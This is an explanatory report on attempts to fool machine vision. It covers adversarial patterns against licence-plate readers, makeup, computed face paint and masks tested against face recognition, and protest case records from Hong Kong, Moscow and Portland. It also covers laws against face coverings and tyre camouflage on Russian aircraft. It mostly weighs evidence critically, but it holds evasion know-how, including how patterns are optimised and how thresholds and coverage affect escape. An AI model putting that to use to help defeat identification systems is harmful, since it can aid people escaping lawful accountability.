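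The pattern came from an automated search that made 31 million attempts against detection software. Bitdefender reports that Swearingen has tested the system against 11 open-source detectors, including the software behind Flock's readers. If that is right, Swearingen knew more about the target than Wang and colleagues knew about their cars, and the result is weaker evidence that a pattern developed on known software will also fool an unknown product.

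The report describes one car and one camera. It doesn't include how many times Swearingen drove past or how often the same camera misses an ordinary Yaris. The video also remained, and anyone who looked through it could very easily recognise the car. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, makes the more modest claim that Swearingen's patterns can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

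Other attempts to fool plate readers used software that anyone can obtain. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) describes an attack designed for one car and one plate, aimed at a single open-source reader. The Decoder reports that the YouTuber Benn Jordan made plate patterns that target the programs YOLOv8 and OpenALPR. Neither test shows whether the attack would fool a police camera.

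Police are also putting plate readers on drones. EFF, a US digital-rights group, quotes a Flock executive telling potential police customers that the company's drones are "flying LPR [licence-plate reader] cameras". A driver trying to evade plate readers would need a pattern that works from above as well as from the roadside.

Independent tests of police products are rare partly because researchers can't easily get the equipment. IPVM, which tests security cameras, quotes a 2024 statement by the American Civil Liberties Union that Flock had steadfastly refused to let IPVM obtain a plate reader, although IPVM had tested those of all Flock's major competitors. Cars and consumer drones are much easier to get, which helps explain why the best evidence on commercial products comes from tests that used road signs to try to fool cars and umbrellas to try to fool drones.

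## Tests of makeup, masks and accessories against face recognition

A face recognition system has to find a face in a picture before it can compare that face with stored ones. People who want to avoid recognition can try to defeat either step. If the software finds a face but can't match it, a person may still identify it later. In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) pointed out that Facebook could ask a user's friends to tag a face that its software had found but not recognised.

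Detection and matching use different algorithms, so a design that defeats one may have no effect on the other. Developers have also replaced the detection algorithms that were standard in 2010, when the best-known makeup of this kind appeared.

### CV Dazzle and face detection

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. The name refers to the bold "dazzle" patterns on First World War ships. The designs combine makeup in unusual places with hair that falls across the face. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the original looks targeted only face detection, and only one algorithm for it, Viola-Jones.

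The Viola-Jones face detector moves a window across the picture at many sizes and compares the brightness of rectangles inside it. It relies on features such as the dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the shadow beneath the nose. A window has to pass about 20 to 25 stages of these comparisons to count as a face, so a design only has to make the window fail one stage. Harvey used makeup and hair to reverse the expected light and dark areas, and tested five looks against four versions of the detector. The detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photographs had the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the results.

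DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* reported that the early looks also fooled the photo-tagging tools Facebook and Google had at the time in tests. By 2016, Facebook's detector could find the face in a photograph of Dazzle-style makeup that Wilber and colleagues uploaded. It still missed some faces in such makeup, but the researchers didn't report how often.

Security systems had by then largely abandoned Viola-Jones for convolutional neural networks. Reversing a few light and dark areas no longer guarantees that detection will fail, because these networks don't depend on the same fixed series of comparisons. Harvey has advised against the first five looks since 2016, and told Communications of the ACM that the concept "would need to be redesigned to work with new algorithms". He designed two new looks for neural networks in 2020, but the published results table covers only the first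 five.

In *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, Noever and McKee (2024) ran pictures of CV Dazzle and other bold makeup through Betaface, a commercial face-analysis service. Betaface found a face in every example they show, but they chose those few pictures to illustrate the makeup failing, so the result doesn't give a detection rate.

The best numbers come from a study of people who wore face paint or tattoos for reasons other than evading face recognition. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues collected 500 pairs of photographs from the web, each showing the same person with and without paint or tattoos. They tested three face detectors, one of them commercial, and two complete recognition systems. In the last two columns, a miss means that the system failed either to process the face or to match it.

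| Share of face covered | No face found, three detectors | Missed by commercial system | Missed by ArcFace (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a third | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| One to two thirds | 3–7% | 4% | 4% |
| Over two thirds | 14–20% | 20% | 31% |

Even heavy paint left most faces detectable and recognisable. But the most heavily covered group had only about 150 pictures, and nobody had designed the paint to fool software. The matching threshold was also loose enough that one in a thousand pairs of strangers would count as a match. With the Metropolitan Police's watchlist of 16,843 entries, that rate would produce about 17 false matches for every passer-by. Police need a much stricter threshold, which would make the system miss more painted faces.

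Harvey also tried to overwhelm Viola-Jones with HyperFace, a fabric pattern from 2015 that made the detector report many faces where none existed. Harvey never tested the pattern against another algorithm and considers all technical camouflage temporary.

### Computed glasses, hats and makeup

Other researchers targeted the matching step with computed patterns. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, traces this work to patterned eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016. AdvHat is a computed sticker worn on a hat, and AdvMakeup is computed eye shadow designed to look natural.

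Noever and McKee proposed a subtler alternative to bold makeup, with darker lines around the brow, nose and jaw. They removed the lines from a picture of a man one at a time and found that those near the eyebrows mattered most. But the man's face was generated by AI, so the test doesn't show that real makeup would work in front of a camera.

### Adversarial Camouflage

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted computed patterns on the faces of 20 people. Working at the University of Luxembourg with funding from the Luxembourg Army, they looked for patterns that anyone could paint on any face without knowing which face recognition model a camera uses.

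They limited the designs to stripes and chevrons, which a few numbers for colour, width and angle can describe. The program laid a pattern over the faces in a public photo collection at 40% opacity and improved it step by step, much as designers compute wearable patches, for up to 500 rounds. In each round, a face recognition model turned every painted face into a list of numbers, y, which the program compared with a reference list, y₀, for the same person. The quantity it minimised was

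L = average of (y · y₀) ÷ (|y| × |y₀|)

This is called cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues used four models to compute patterns and tested the patterns on ten, of which seven were convolutional networks and three were transformers, a newer type. Before painting anyone, they had the image generator in ChatGPT add the best patterns to photographs, so that the paint followed the shape of the face. In these pictures, the best chevron pattern reduced average recognition accuracy to 26%.

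They then took 1,120 photographs of the volunteers from two distances and in five head positions. Each person appeared without paint, with a random pattern and with two computed ones. Painting a pattern took five to ten minutes. The table shows how accurately some of the models matched photographs of the same person.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons | Computed stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
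| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 62.3% |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

The computed chevrons clearly reduced recognition more than random paint did, but on average the models still recognised four out of five painted faces. The effect depended heavily on the model. TransFace, which the researchers had used to compute the chevrons, still recognised 91% of faces, while a FaceNet model they had not used for this pattern recognised fewer than half.

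With the chevrons, accuracy was 26% in the generated pictures and 80% on real faces, so the pictures greatly exaggerated the pattern's effect. The three patterns ranked in the same order in the pictures as on real faces, so the pictures may still help designers choose what to paint.

All the photographs of a person were taken on the same day, in steady light and at high quality, which made matching easy. The paint lowered the similarity scores considerably, but often not below the threshold. A blurred street picture compared with an old custody photograph would start with a lower score, so the same paint might be enough to prevent a match. Several volunteers also said they couldn't unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that Face ID's threshold is particularly strict, but they didn't measure how often it failed to unlock a phone. Their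 measured results come only from research models and still photographs.

### Commercial systems and live cameras

Wei and colleagues call transferring attacks to unknown commercial systems a central challenge, and note that flat accessories work less well against these systems. They cite AT3D as a notable exception. It is a textured 3D mesh that its designers printed and fitted to the face. In physical tests it got past two phone systems, two access-control systems and four commercial services that check for fake faces.

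These successes show that a physical disguise can fool a commercial product. But people stand close to a phone or an entry gate and look into it, which they seldom do with a street camera. AT3D also needs special 3D printing and a precise fit, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out, and passersby on a street would probably notice it. Wei and colleagues find that the field still lacks both standard tests that use video from several angles and studies of how a disguise performs when the system or its threshold changes.

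In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2025) tested disguises on people who walked past live cameras. Designers came up with 120 ideas without using a face recognition model to compute them. The team tried 50 of the ideas in the laboratory and turned the 19 that worked into seven wearable disguises. Fourteen people then wore the disguises as they walked past cameras on a corridor door, in the corner of a hall ceiling and at head height, as at an entry gate.

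The recognition software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so a miss there would be weak evidence that the disguise worked. The larger experiment, with 39 people and three open-source models, therefore used only the gate. Some of its results contradicted earlier papers, and Petrelli and colleagues concluded that computed changes to digital images work well but don't capture the complexity of live recognition.

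### Ordinary masks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. Because of the pandemic, it measured the effect of masks on a far larger scale than any makeup study has. The first results, published in July 2020, covered 89 commercial algorithms developed before the pandemic. Even the best had error rates of 5% to 50% on masked faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre-pandemic lowered by masks*.

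Four months later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. They used 6.2 million photographs from US immigration and border records. They drew masks on the border photographs with software, then had each algorithm compare these with unmasked application photographs. They set the threshold so that no more than one in 100,000 pairs of strangers would match.

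The most accurate algorithms failed to recognise 0.3% to 0.5% of people without masks and 2.4% to 5% of people with them. They still recognised about 95% of people wearing the mask with the greatest coverage, which hid about 70% of the face. Some other algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of unmasked faces missed 10% to 40% of masked ones.

Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces to a tenth of their pre-pandemic level. Ngan and colleagues took this as evidence that companies were adapting, though they didn't know which algorithms had been designed to handle masks. The median error rate fell by only about 25%.

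Misses increased as masks covered more of the face. For the median newer algorithm, a mask that left the nose uncovered increased misses about sixfold compared with a bare face, a mask in the usual position about 20-fold, and one that reached almost to the eyes about 30-fold. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light blue ones, but the reason is unknown.

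These figures are six years old, so current algorithms may well do better. The masks were plain and added digitally, and the people were mostly looking at the camera. The test compared pairs of photographs rather than searching a watchlist. Street cameras take worse pictures, so face recognition using them would probably miss more masked people than in the NIST test.

A mask mainly interferes with matching rather than detection. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) tested three face detectors on people standing close to the camera in a bright room. On average, the detectors found masked faces 97% of the time, but faces covered with the hands only 8% of the time. They almost always found a face printed on a T-shirt, so a system may try to match the printed face if the wearer hides the real one.

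Other clothing has given mixed results. When Wilber and colleagues ran existing photo collections through Facebook's detector, it found 96% of faces with sunglasses and 95% of those with hats. It found 88% of faces in a collection where scarves covered only the mouth, but 57% in one where they usually covered the nose as well. People in the second scarf collection also tended to close their eyes, which may explain part of the difference.

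### How the threshold and watchlist affect escape

The same disguise can succeed or fail depending on the threshold. A longer watchlist creates more chances for a false alert, which gives police a reason to raise the threshold. If each comparison has a small chance f of a false match, and the watchlist has N entries, then the chance F that an innocent passer-by causes an alert is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

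A 2022 police test in London, which Petrelli and colleagues cite, shows the same relationship. The system raised false alerts for 0.002% of faces with a watchlist of 1,000 and 0.017% with one of 10,000. Divided by the number of watchlist entries, both rates come to about two false matches per 100 million comparisons.

Now suppose that a system scores similarity from 0 to 100. Strangers score 20 on average, and two pictures of the same person score 84. A disguise lowers the wanted person's average to 68. All scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and police accept one false alert per 10,000 innocent passers-by. These scores are invented, but the effect is general:

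| Watchlist entries | Allowed false matches per comparison | Threshold needed | Missed without disguise | Missed with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 61.6 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 64.9 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 68.0 | 2.3% | 50% |

If the system allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons, as in the 2021 face-paint study, the threshold would be only 44.7 and the disguise would work 0.2% of the time. A disguise that rarely works in a one-to-one test may therefore work much better against a watchlist search.

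A longer list helps the wanted person only if police raise the threshold. If they kept it at 61.6 while the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 entries, the disguised person would still escape 21% of the time, but false alerts would rise to one per 1,000 passers-by.

The table's figures are also for a single picture. A camera may take several as someone walks past, and each is another chance of detection, as with patterned clothing. Three independent pictures would cut the 35% chance of escape to about 4%, though the drop would be smaller if the pictures were similar.

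People without a disguise also go unrecognized more often than the table suggests. In the London test, held on a sunny summer day, the system missed 11% of the volunteers it was looking for.

### Computed makeup and simple covering

Covering the face is better supported by evidence than computed makeup. NIST tested masks on 152 algorithms, including commercial ones, while the best makeup study used 20 people and ten research models. Covering the face also requires no computation and no guess about which model the camera uses, though the size of its effect varies between algorithms.

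It is unclear whether an ordinary mask works better than computed paint. The best algorithms NIST tested missed up to 5% of masked faces, and the four models that best resisted the painted chevrons missed about 3% to 6%. These figures can't be compared directly because the tests used different thresholds and photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity, but they didn't test the two side by side.

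How much of the face is covered probably matters more than whether a mask or makeup covers it. A surgical mask leaves the eyes and forehead visible, and good algorithms can often match a face from those alone. Hiding nearly the whole face can prevent detection, but it is hard to do for long without attracting attention. Harvey also warns that masks are illegal in some cities.

Bold makeup also attracts attention. Wilber and colleagues note that people remember distinctive faces more easily, which is a disadvantage where officers stand beside the cameras. Software may also detect the disguise itself. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2026) reports an average error rate of about 9% for a program that distinguishes realistic disguise makeup from ordinary faces.

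## Protesters and police cameras: the case record

The laboratory tests of makeup and masks measured how often software failed to match a face. Records from protests can't provide such a rate, but they show what happened when people tried to hide from cameras that police could use against them. These are the main cases since 2019:

| Date and place | What people used | System they faced | What happened | Evidence on whether it worked |
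|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 2019, Hong Kong | Masks, goggles, umbrellas, lasers | Street and station cameras, possibly with face recognition | Over 2,000 arrests by October | No measurement |
| 2019–2021, London | Makeup | Cameras at King's Cross and elsewhere | Monthly silent walks | No measurement |
| 9 February 2020, Moscow | Makeup | The city's face recognition network | Police detained the group at the scene | The campaigners' own checks |
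| 2020, United States | Makeup | One iPhone | The phone failed to recognise its owner on her fifth try | One person's trial |
| 14 June 2025, Portland, Oregon | A gas mask | A face search on a newspaper photograph | The FBI identified the man, who went to prison | None, since the photograph reportedly showed him unmasked |
| Autumn 2025, Portland | Inflatable costumes | Cameras and officers' phones | Protests continued in costume | No measurement |

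### Hong Kong: covering up in a crowd

Security Today (2019) reported that Hong Kong's protesters wore medical masks or gas masks with goggles, and that some put reflective tape over the goggles. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) described how umbrellas hid people who were removing railings or starting fires. When someone shouted "it's raining!", others came over to cover them. Protesters also held umbrellas in front of CCTV cameras, and they painted over or smashed cameras in subway stations.

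The protesters clearly meant these methods to work. A 22-year-old volunteer first aider told CNN that she feared the police would blame her for a crime she hadn't committed, or identify her online later. But masks also hide faces from officers and press photographers, and gas masks protect against tear gas, so people had good reasons to wear them whether or not they defeated any software.

The Hong Kong police refused requests for information about their use of face recognition, according to Fortune (2019), so nobody outside the force could tell how much software protesters had to defeat. Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters* reports more than 2,000 arrests by October. That total doesn't separate people officers caught on the street from those they identified afterwards.

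The evidence on lasers is even weaker. The Independent's *Hong Kong protesters use lasers to avoid facial recognition cameras* relied on a video from a freelance journalist, and a tweet making the same claim went viral. The Independent also described protesters pointing lasers at an officer's face, so cameras were not the only target. A beam aimed into a lens can spoil the picture, but someone has to keep it there. No one seems to have tested lasers on Hong Kong's cameras.

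BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops* reports that police arrested a student, who was carrying ten laser pointers, on suspicion of possessing offensive weapons and later released him. Protesters responded by shining lasers together at the Hong Kong Space Museum to dispute the idea that a laser pen is a serious weapon.

### London and Moscow: makeup as a statement

Four artists founded the Dazzle Club in August 2019, after the developer of London's King's Cross estate had to admit using face recognition there. The club says on its own page that it held monthly silent walks for two years in CV Dazzle makeup, which Adam Harvey had designed against a much older face detector. In *Face masks to decoy t-shirts* (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2019), Emily Roderick, one of the four, said the group was "hiding in plain sight".

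Her co-founder Anna Hart told Cardiff Journalism, "I don't call it a protest," and described the events as a form of performance that might draw attention to surveillance. During the pandemic the group met by video call, and people at home taped paper to their foreheads or drew on their cheeks with lipstick. These meetings involved no street cameras, which suggests that defeating them had never been the main purpose.

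The London walks inspired a Moscow campaign called Sledui ("Follow"), which advised people to paint their faces with bright, asymmetric patterns and thick black marks. The campaign was mainly meant as a visible symbol of discontent with the city's face recognition system, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020). The organisers also hoped for some practical effect. The artist Katrin Nenasheva wrote that makeup offered protection "for a few minutes", and Sledui told readers that the campaigners had checked the advice themselves. These claims are much weaker evidence than a test on the city's own cameras would be.

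RFE/RL's *Russian Anti-Surveillance Activists Detained At Moscow Protest* reports that the group gathered at noon on 9 February 2020 outside the presidential administration's offices to paint their faces before a march. Police took less than 20 minutes to detain them. Nenasheva wrote from a police car that officers had detained everyone, and the group cancelled a lecture on face painting planned for that afternoon. The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020) reports that police made the arrests a few minutes into the march itself.

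The officers were standing in front of the group and did not need to recognise anyone, so these detentions don't show whether the makeup worked against the cameras, though they are sometimes treated as evidence that it failed.

Later detentions in Moscow show more clearly what a disguise would have had to do. Police used face recognition to stop Georgy Malets on his way to a rally in January 2021, according to Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021). Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reported that police visited dozens of people at home after they took part in a rally that April for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. On 12 June 2022, a public holiday, face recognition helped police detain 43 people in the metro, according to figures from the rights group OVD-Info reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). The group counted at least 67 detentions nationwide that day.

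Wearing makeup only at the rally would not have protected Malets or the people in the metro. Police who already have someone's photograph can wait to spot them on an ordinary journey, so that person would need a disguise every time they passed a camera.

### The United States: makeup, costumes and a tattoo

CV Dazzle makeup spread on social media among American protesters in 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. One protester, Poellinitz, tested it on her own iPhone. Digital Trends reports that the phone still recognised her after her first attempts but failed to on the fifth, when she had added press-on gems. This is one of the few reported tests by a protester, but it involved only one person and one phone.

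The makeup tutorials came back in 2025, when protests spread against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* answers "Probably not" and warns that tear gas and pepper spray cling to makeup and make it harder to remove. It repeats the American Civil Liberties Union's advice to wear masks, bandanas or sunglasses instead. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* likewise suggests that the most effective gear may be clothing people already own.

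The Juneau Independent reported that protesters outside the ICE building in Portland had begun wearing inflatable costumes. The costumes were probably mostly for show, but one that covers the head can hide a face as well as a mask can, and it also disguises the wearer's build.

By then federal agents could identify people on the street with a phone app instead of relying on fixed cameras. The app adapts technology from border checks, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* (2026) describes an internal plan, obtained by 404 Media, to give a face recognition app to more than 1,200 local police departments. An officer with a phone can stand close and choose the angle, so a disguise benefits less from poor image quality than it would with a street camera.

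The most detailed record comes from a criminal case. On 14 June 2025 Robert Jacob Hoopes threw a rock that injured an ICE officer at the Portland building. He later pleaded guilty to assault. The FBI found him in several steps, which Fox News took from the criminal complaint and Brynelson (2025), in *Portland man accused by federal government of assaulting ICE officer*, took from court records:

1. Investigators put a photograph from the website of The Oregonian, a local newspaper, into commercial face recognition software.
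2. The software returned 30 possible matches from public databases.
3. Agents looked through them and found a picture in a Reed College photo album from April 2023. It showed a man with the same forearm tattoo.
4. The college's director of community safety gave prosecutors Hoopes's address and phone number.
5. Agents arrested him on 25 July, almost six weeks after the protest.

A judge sentenced an anti-ICE protester to 30 months in prison in June 2026 (Rush, 2026, *Anti-ICE protester sentenced to 30 months in prison*).

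Hoopes had a gas mask that day, but he told the Portland Mercury that someone gave it to him after agents had begun using tear gas, so it was probably not meant to hide his face from cameras. The Post Millennial, a strongly partisan outlet, reported in *Portland Antifa-affiliated rioter Robert Hoopes sentenced to 2.5 years in prison* that the newspaper photograph showed him without a mask. If so, the case shows only one thing about masks, which is that they have to stay on whenever anyone might take a picture. The software also had little to do. It produced 30 candidates, and people then identified him using a tattoo and a phone call.

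### What arrest records leave out

Arrests lead to court files and news stories, but a protester who stays unidentified leaves neither and has good reason not to tell a reporter how they avoided identification.

For the US protests, there are counts of people arrested or charged, but no matching count of people whom investigators looked for and couldn't find. ProPublica and Frontline found more than 300 protesters and bystanders whom officers had arrested on charges such as assaulting or obstructing immigration agents. *Caught in the Crackdown* (Thompson and Schonder, 2026) reports that many of those cases failed. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, counted about 40 people who have faced federal charges in Portland alone.

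Even a perfect list of arrests would not reveal whether masks work. Suppose a share *m* of the crowd wore masks, and a share *a* of the people whom police identified had worn them. The risk to a masked person, relative to an unmasked one, is

R = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [m ÷ (1 − m)]

Suppose 60% of the people identified had worn masks. If 90% of the crowd wore masks, R is 1.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.17, so a masked person's risk of being identified was about a sixth of an unmasked person's. If 30% of the crowd wore them, the same 60% gives an R of 3.5, so a masked person's risk was 3.5 times as high as an unmasked person's. These numbers are invented because we have no reliable figure for either share from any of the protests above.

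A value of R would still be hard to interpret. In Hong Kong, people took particular care to hide while doing something illegal, and police presumably searched hardest for those people. Masks could therefore look useless, or even harmful, when they actually helped.

The records also don't reliably show what part the software played. Brynelson's account of the Hoopes case mentions the tattoo, the newspaper photographs and the college's pictures but not the face search, so a researcher counting face recognition cases from that article alone would have missed this one.

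### How police find people without a face match

Police have many other ways to identify protesters who cover their faces. In Hong Kong, they went after phones and the people who ran online groups. Mozur (2019) reported in the New York Times that officers grabbed Colin Cheung by the jaw and tried to unlock an iPhone with his face. They failed because he had switched off face login as they seized him. Police also arrested the administrator of a group on Telegram, a messaging app protesters used to share information.

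Protesters knew that tickets and phones could show that they had been at a demonstration. CNN found them using new SIM cards, code names, and single-journey subway tickets instead of travel cards registered in their names. Each precaution protects against a different kind of record that wearing a mask does not affect.

Clothing and tattoos can link a picture of a masked person to one of the same person unmasked. L.A. Taco also lists gait. The search can take place weeks later, when it is too late to cover up. Friends, employers and colleges can then supply the person's name or address, as Reed College did.

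Hiding can also attract attention, as bold makeup does. *Privacy Protests*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, argues that police tend to regard people who evade surveillance as criminals, even though they may only be protesting it.

A disguise is less conspicuous when many people wear it. A mask that would draw attention on a quiet street did not in Hong Kong, where thousands of protesters wore one. Bold makeup has never become that common at a protest, so people who wear it still stand out.

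### Laws against covering the face

Governments have also made it an offence to cover one's face. An officer can therefore arrest a masked person without knowing who they are, and the arrest will usually lead to their identification.

Hong Kong's government banned face coverings at protests in October 2019. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. Privacy International notes that the ban let police charge protesters on the spot. The city's Court of Final Appeal upheld the ban in December 2020 for lawful marches and meetings as well as illegal ones.

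In England and Wales, a new offence of concealing one's identity came into force on 29 June 2026, Byline Times (2026) reported. It applies only inside an area that police have designated. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, sets out the conditions:

- An officer of at least the rank of inspector must reasonably believe that a protest is taking place or may do so.
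- The protest must have involved offences or be likely to, and the designation must help prevent or control them.
- A designation can last no more than 48 hours. The campaign group Liberty gives 24 hours as the limit, which presumably refers to the period before any extension.
- The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine, or both.
- People who cover their faces for health, religion or work are exempt.

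Police could already order people in some areas to remove a face covering, but the government argued that a person could comply, walk somewhere else and put it back on. The new offence covers anyone "wearing or otherwise using" an item that conceals their own identity or somebody else's. On that wording, holding an umbrella over another protester could be a crime in a designated area. It is less clear whether face paint is an "item", and the courts may have to decide.

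The United States has no general federal ban on masks, but since 5 November 2025 a Department of Homeland Security rule has restricted them on and near federal property. The rule forbids wearing a mask to avoid identification while breaking any federal, state or local law. *New DHS Rules Affecting Protests Near Federal Property* (2025), an explainer from ICNL, a group that studies protest law, notes that the other offence could be as minor as jaywalking. The underlying law allows up to 30 days in prison or a $5,000 fine, while the fine schedule sets $200 for the mask offence. Spencer Reynolds, a former Homeland Security lawyer, told The Intercept (2025) that the department evidently thought the regulation allowed it to operate well away from federal property.

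The same rule also forbids "loud or unusual noise". In December 2025, in *Longworth v. Trump*, a federal court stopped the government from enforcing the noise provision on the sidewalks around one federal building in Eugene, Oregon. The order doesn't cover the mask provision (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

State mask laws vary, and ICNL's *Anti-Mask Laws and the First Amendment* counts ten states that restrict masks only when worn for a particular unlawful purpose. North Carolina goes further, and in 2024 its legislators overrode the governor's veto to strengthen a 1953 ban, according to PolitiFact. ABC News' *North Carolina's restrictions on public mask-wearing are now law after key revisions* lists exceptions for health, holiday costumes, theatre and workplace safety. The law also allows longer sentences for crimes committed while wearing a mask.

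In Nassau County, on Long Island in New York, hiding one's identity with a face covering in public can bring a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. A judge dismissed a challenge to the law by people with disabilities, according to ABC News' *Federal lawsuit challenging mask ban in suburban New York county dismissed*. In September 2024, county police arrested a pro-Palestinian protester for wearing a kaffiyeh, a traditional Arab headdress. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and his lawyer told ABC News that the case showed how police could abuse such a vague law.

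Several states have tried to stop law enforcement officers from wearing masks. California passed such a law in 2025, and New Jersey, Connecticut, Oregon and Washington followed in spring 2026. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job* reports that a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against California's law in February. Another court blocked enforcement of New York's mask ban in August, according to News 12.

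### Is it worth doing if it doesn't work?

In *Resisting Surveillance Through Art*, an essay published by the National Communication Association (2015), surveillance scholar Torin Monahan argues that art projects such as CV Dazzle treat surveillance as inevitable and leave each person to adapt to it. He objects to Harvey's comparison of the makeup to animal camouflage because it implies that people who fail to adapt will become prey, and perhaps deserve to.

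Monahan also objects to a universal "we" under surveillance. Police watch some groups far more closely than others, and a fashionable white model in face paint can play at looking suspicious in a way that a young black man who is already under suspicion can't. He would prefer work that makes institutions more transparent and leads people to act together. Os Keyes, in *Now You See It* (2021), calls the makeup "an individualistic fashion statement masquerading as effectual tech resistance".

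The artist Zach Blas, whose masks Monahan has also discussed, sees masks as a form of collective action. Blas told Vice for *Weaponizing Our Faces* that masks worn by groups such as Pussy Riot and the Zapatistas make the group highly visible as a group, and that hiding is not their main purpose. *Dazzles, Decoys, Deities* (2017) adds that recognition software runs out of sight and too fast for anyone to watch, so criticising it requires making it visible. Face paint can do that even if the software still recognises the face.

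Both arguments are persuasive, but for different cases. Monahan's criticism fits a jacket that someone buys to protect only themselves, but it fits Hong Kong poorly, where strangers held umbrellas over one another. Blas's defence fits the Moscow campaign, which openly put the symbol first and got international press coverage within days. That defence doesn't help people who wear the makeup believing it will hide them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls adversarial clothing mostly "security theater" and worries that people will rely on it by mistake.

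There is little evidence that visibly refusing surveillance changes policy, but more conventional routes, such as court challenges, have not done much better. The activist Alyona Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Moscow's use of face recognition at a 2019 protest (Human Rights Watch, *Moscow’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*, 2020). Two years after they complained, police were still using the system to detain people in the metro. In London, the High Court dismissed the challenge to the Metropolitan Police's face recognition policy.

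## Painted trucks and tyre-covered aircraft in the war in Ukraine

Like protesters who painted their faces, armies that disguise their equipment rarely learn whether the disguise worked, and outsiders know even less. In the war in Ukraine, Russian crews laid car tyres on bombers in 2023 and painted stripes on trucks in 2026. Many experts think they did both to confuse machine vision. Nobody has reported that Russia used a machine-vision model to design either disguise, so both count as improvised camouflage.

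### Tyres on bombers

The tyres appeared in late August 2023 at Engels-2, a Russian bomber base about 300 miles (480 km) from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on their upper surfaces. Crews soon covered smaller aircraft too. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched a photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34 with a satellite picture of a base near Voronezh.

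Most early guesses were that the tyres were for physical protection. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces are using car tires to try and protect Tu-95 bombers* (2023) reported a suggestion by the news site Militarnyi that the tyres were a defence against attack drones, though they might also catch fire. Cotovio and Mezzofiore's CNN report, *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, quoted experts who thought the tyres might stop fragments from a blast overhead or make the aircraft harder to see at night. A NATO official also thought they were meant to protect against drones, but didn't know whether they would have any effect.

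The War Zone argued that Russia was trying to confuse missiles. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. It first used the new version on 23 August, five days before a satellite photographed tyres on a Tu-95 at Engels-2. According to a Ukrainian official, the missile uses GPS to reach a set location, then searches with an infrared camera for a target that matches a stored picture. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. Rows of tyres would change an aircraft's infrared outline and might prevent a match.

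The timing doesn't show whether the tyres were meant to counter missiles or drones. Earlier drone attacks on Engels-2 hadn't led anyone to put out tyres, which favours the missile explanation. But Cotovio and Mezzofiore report that Ukraine had also attacked other bomber bases with drones that August, which could equally explain a new defence against drones. The Neptune's range was about 400 km, so it couldn't have reached Engels-2 without modification.

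At a public event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript in CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She was arguing that armies retrain their models too slowly. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings.

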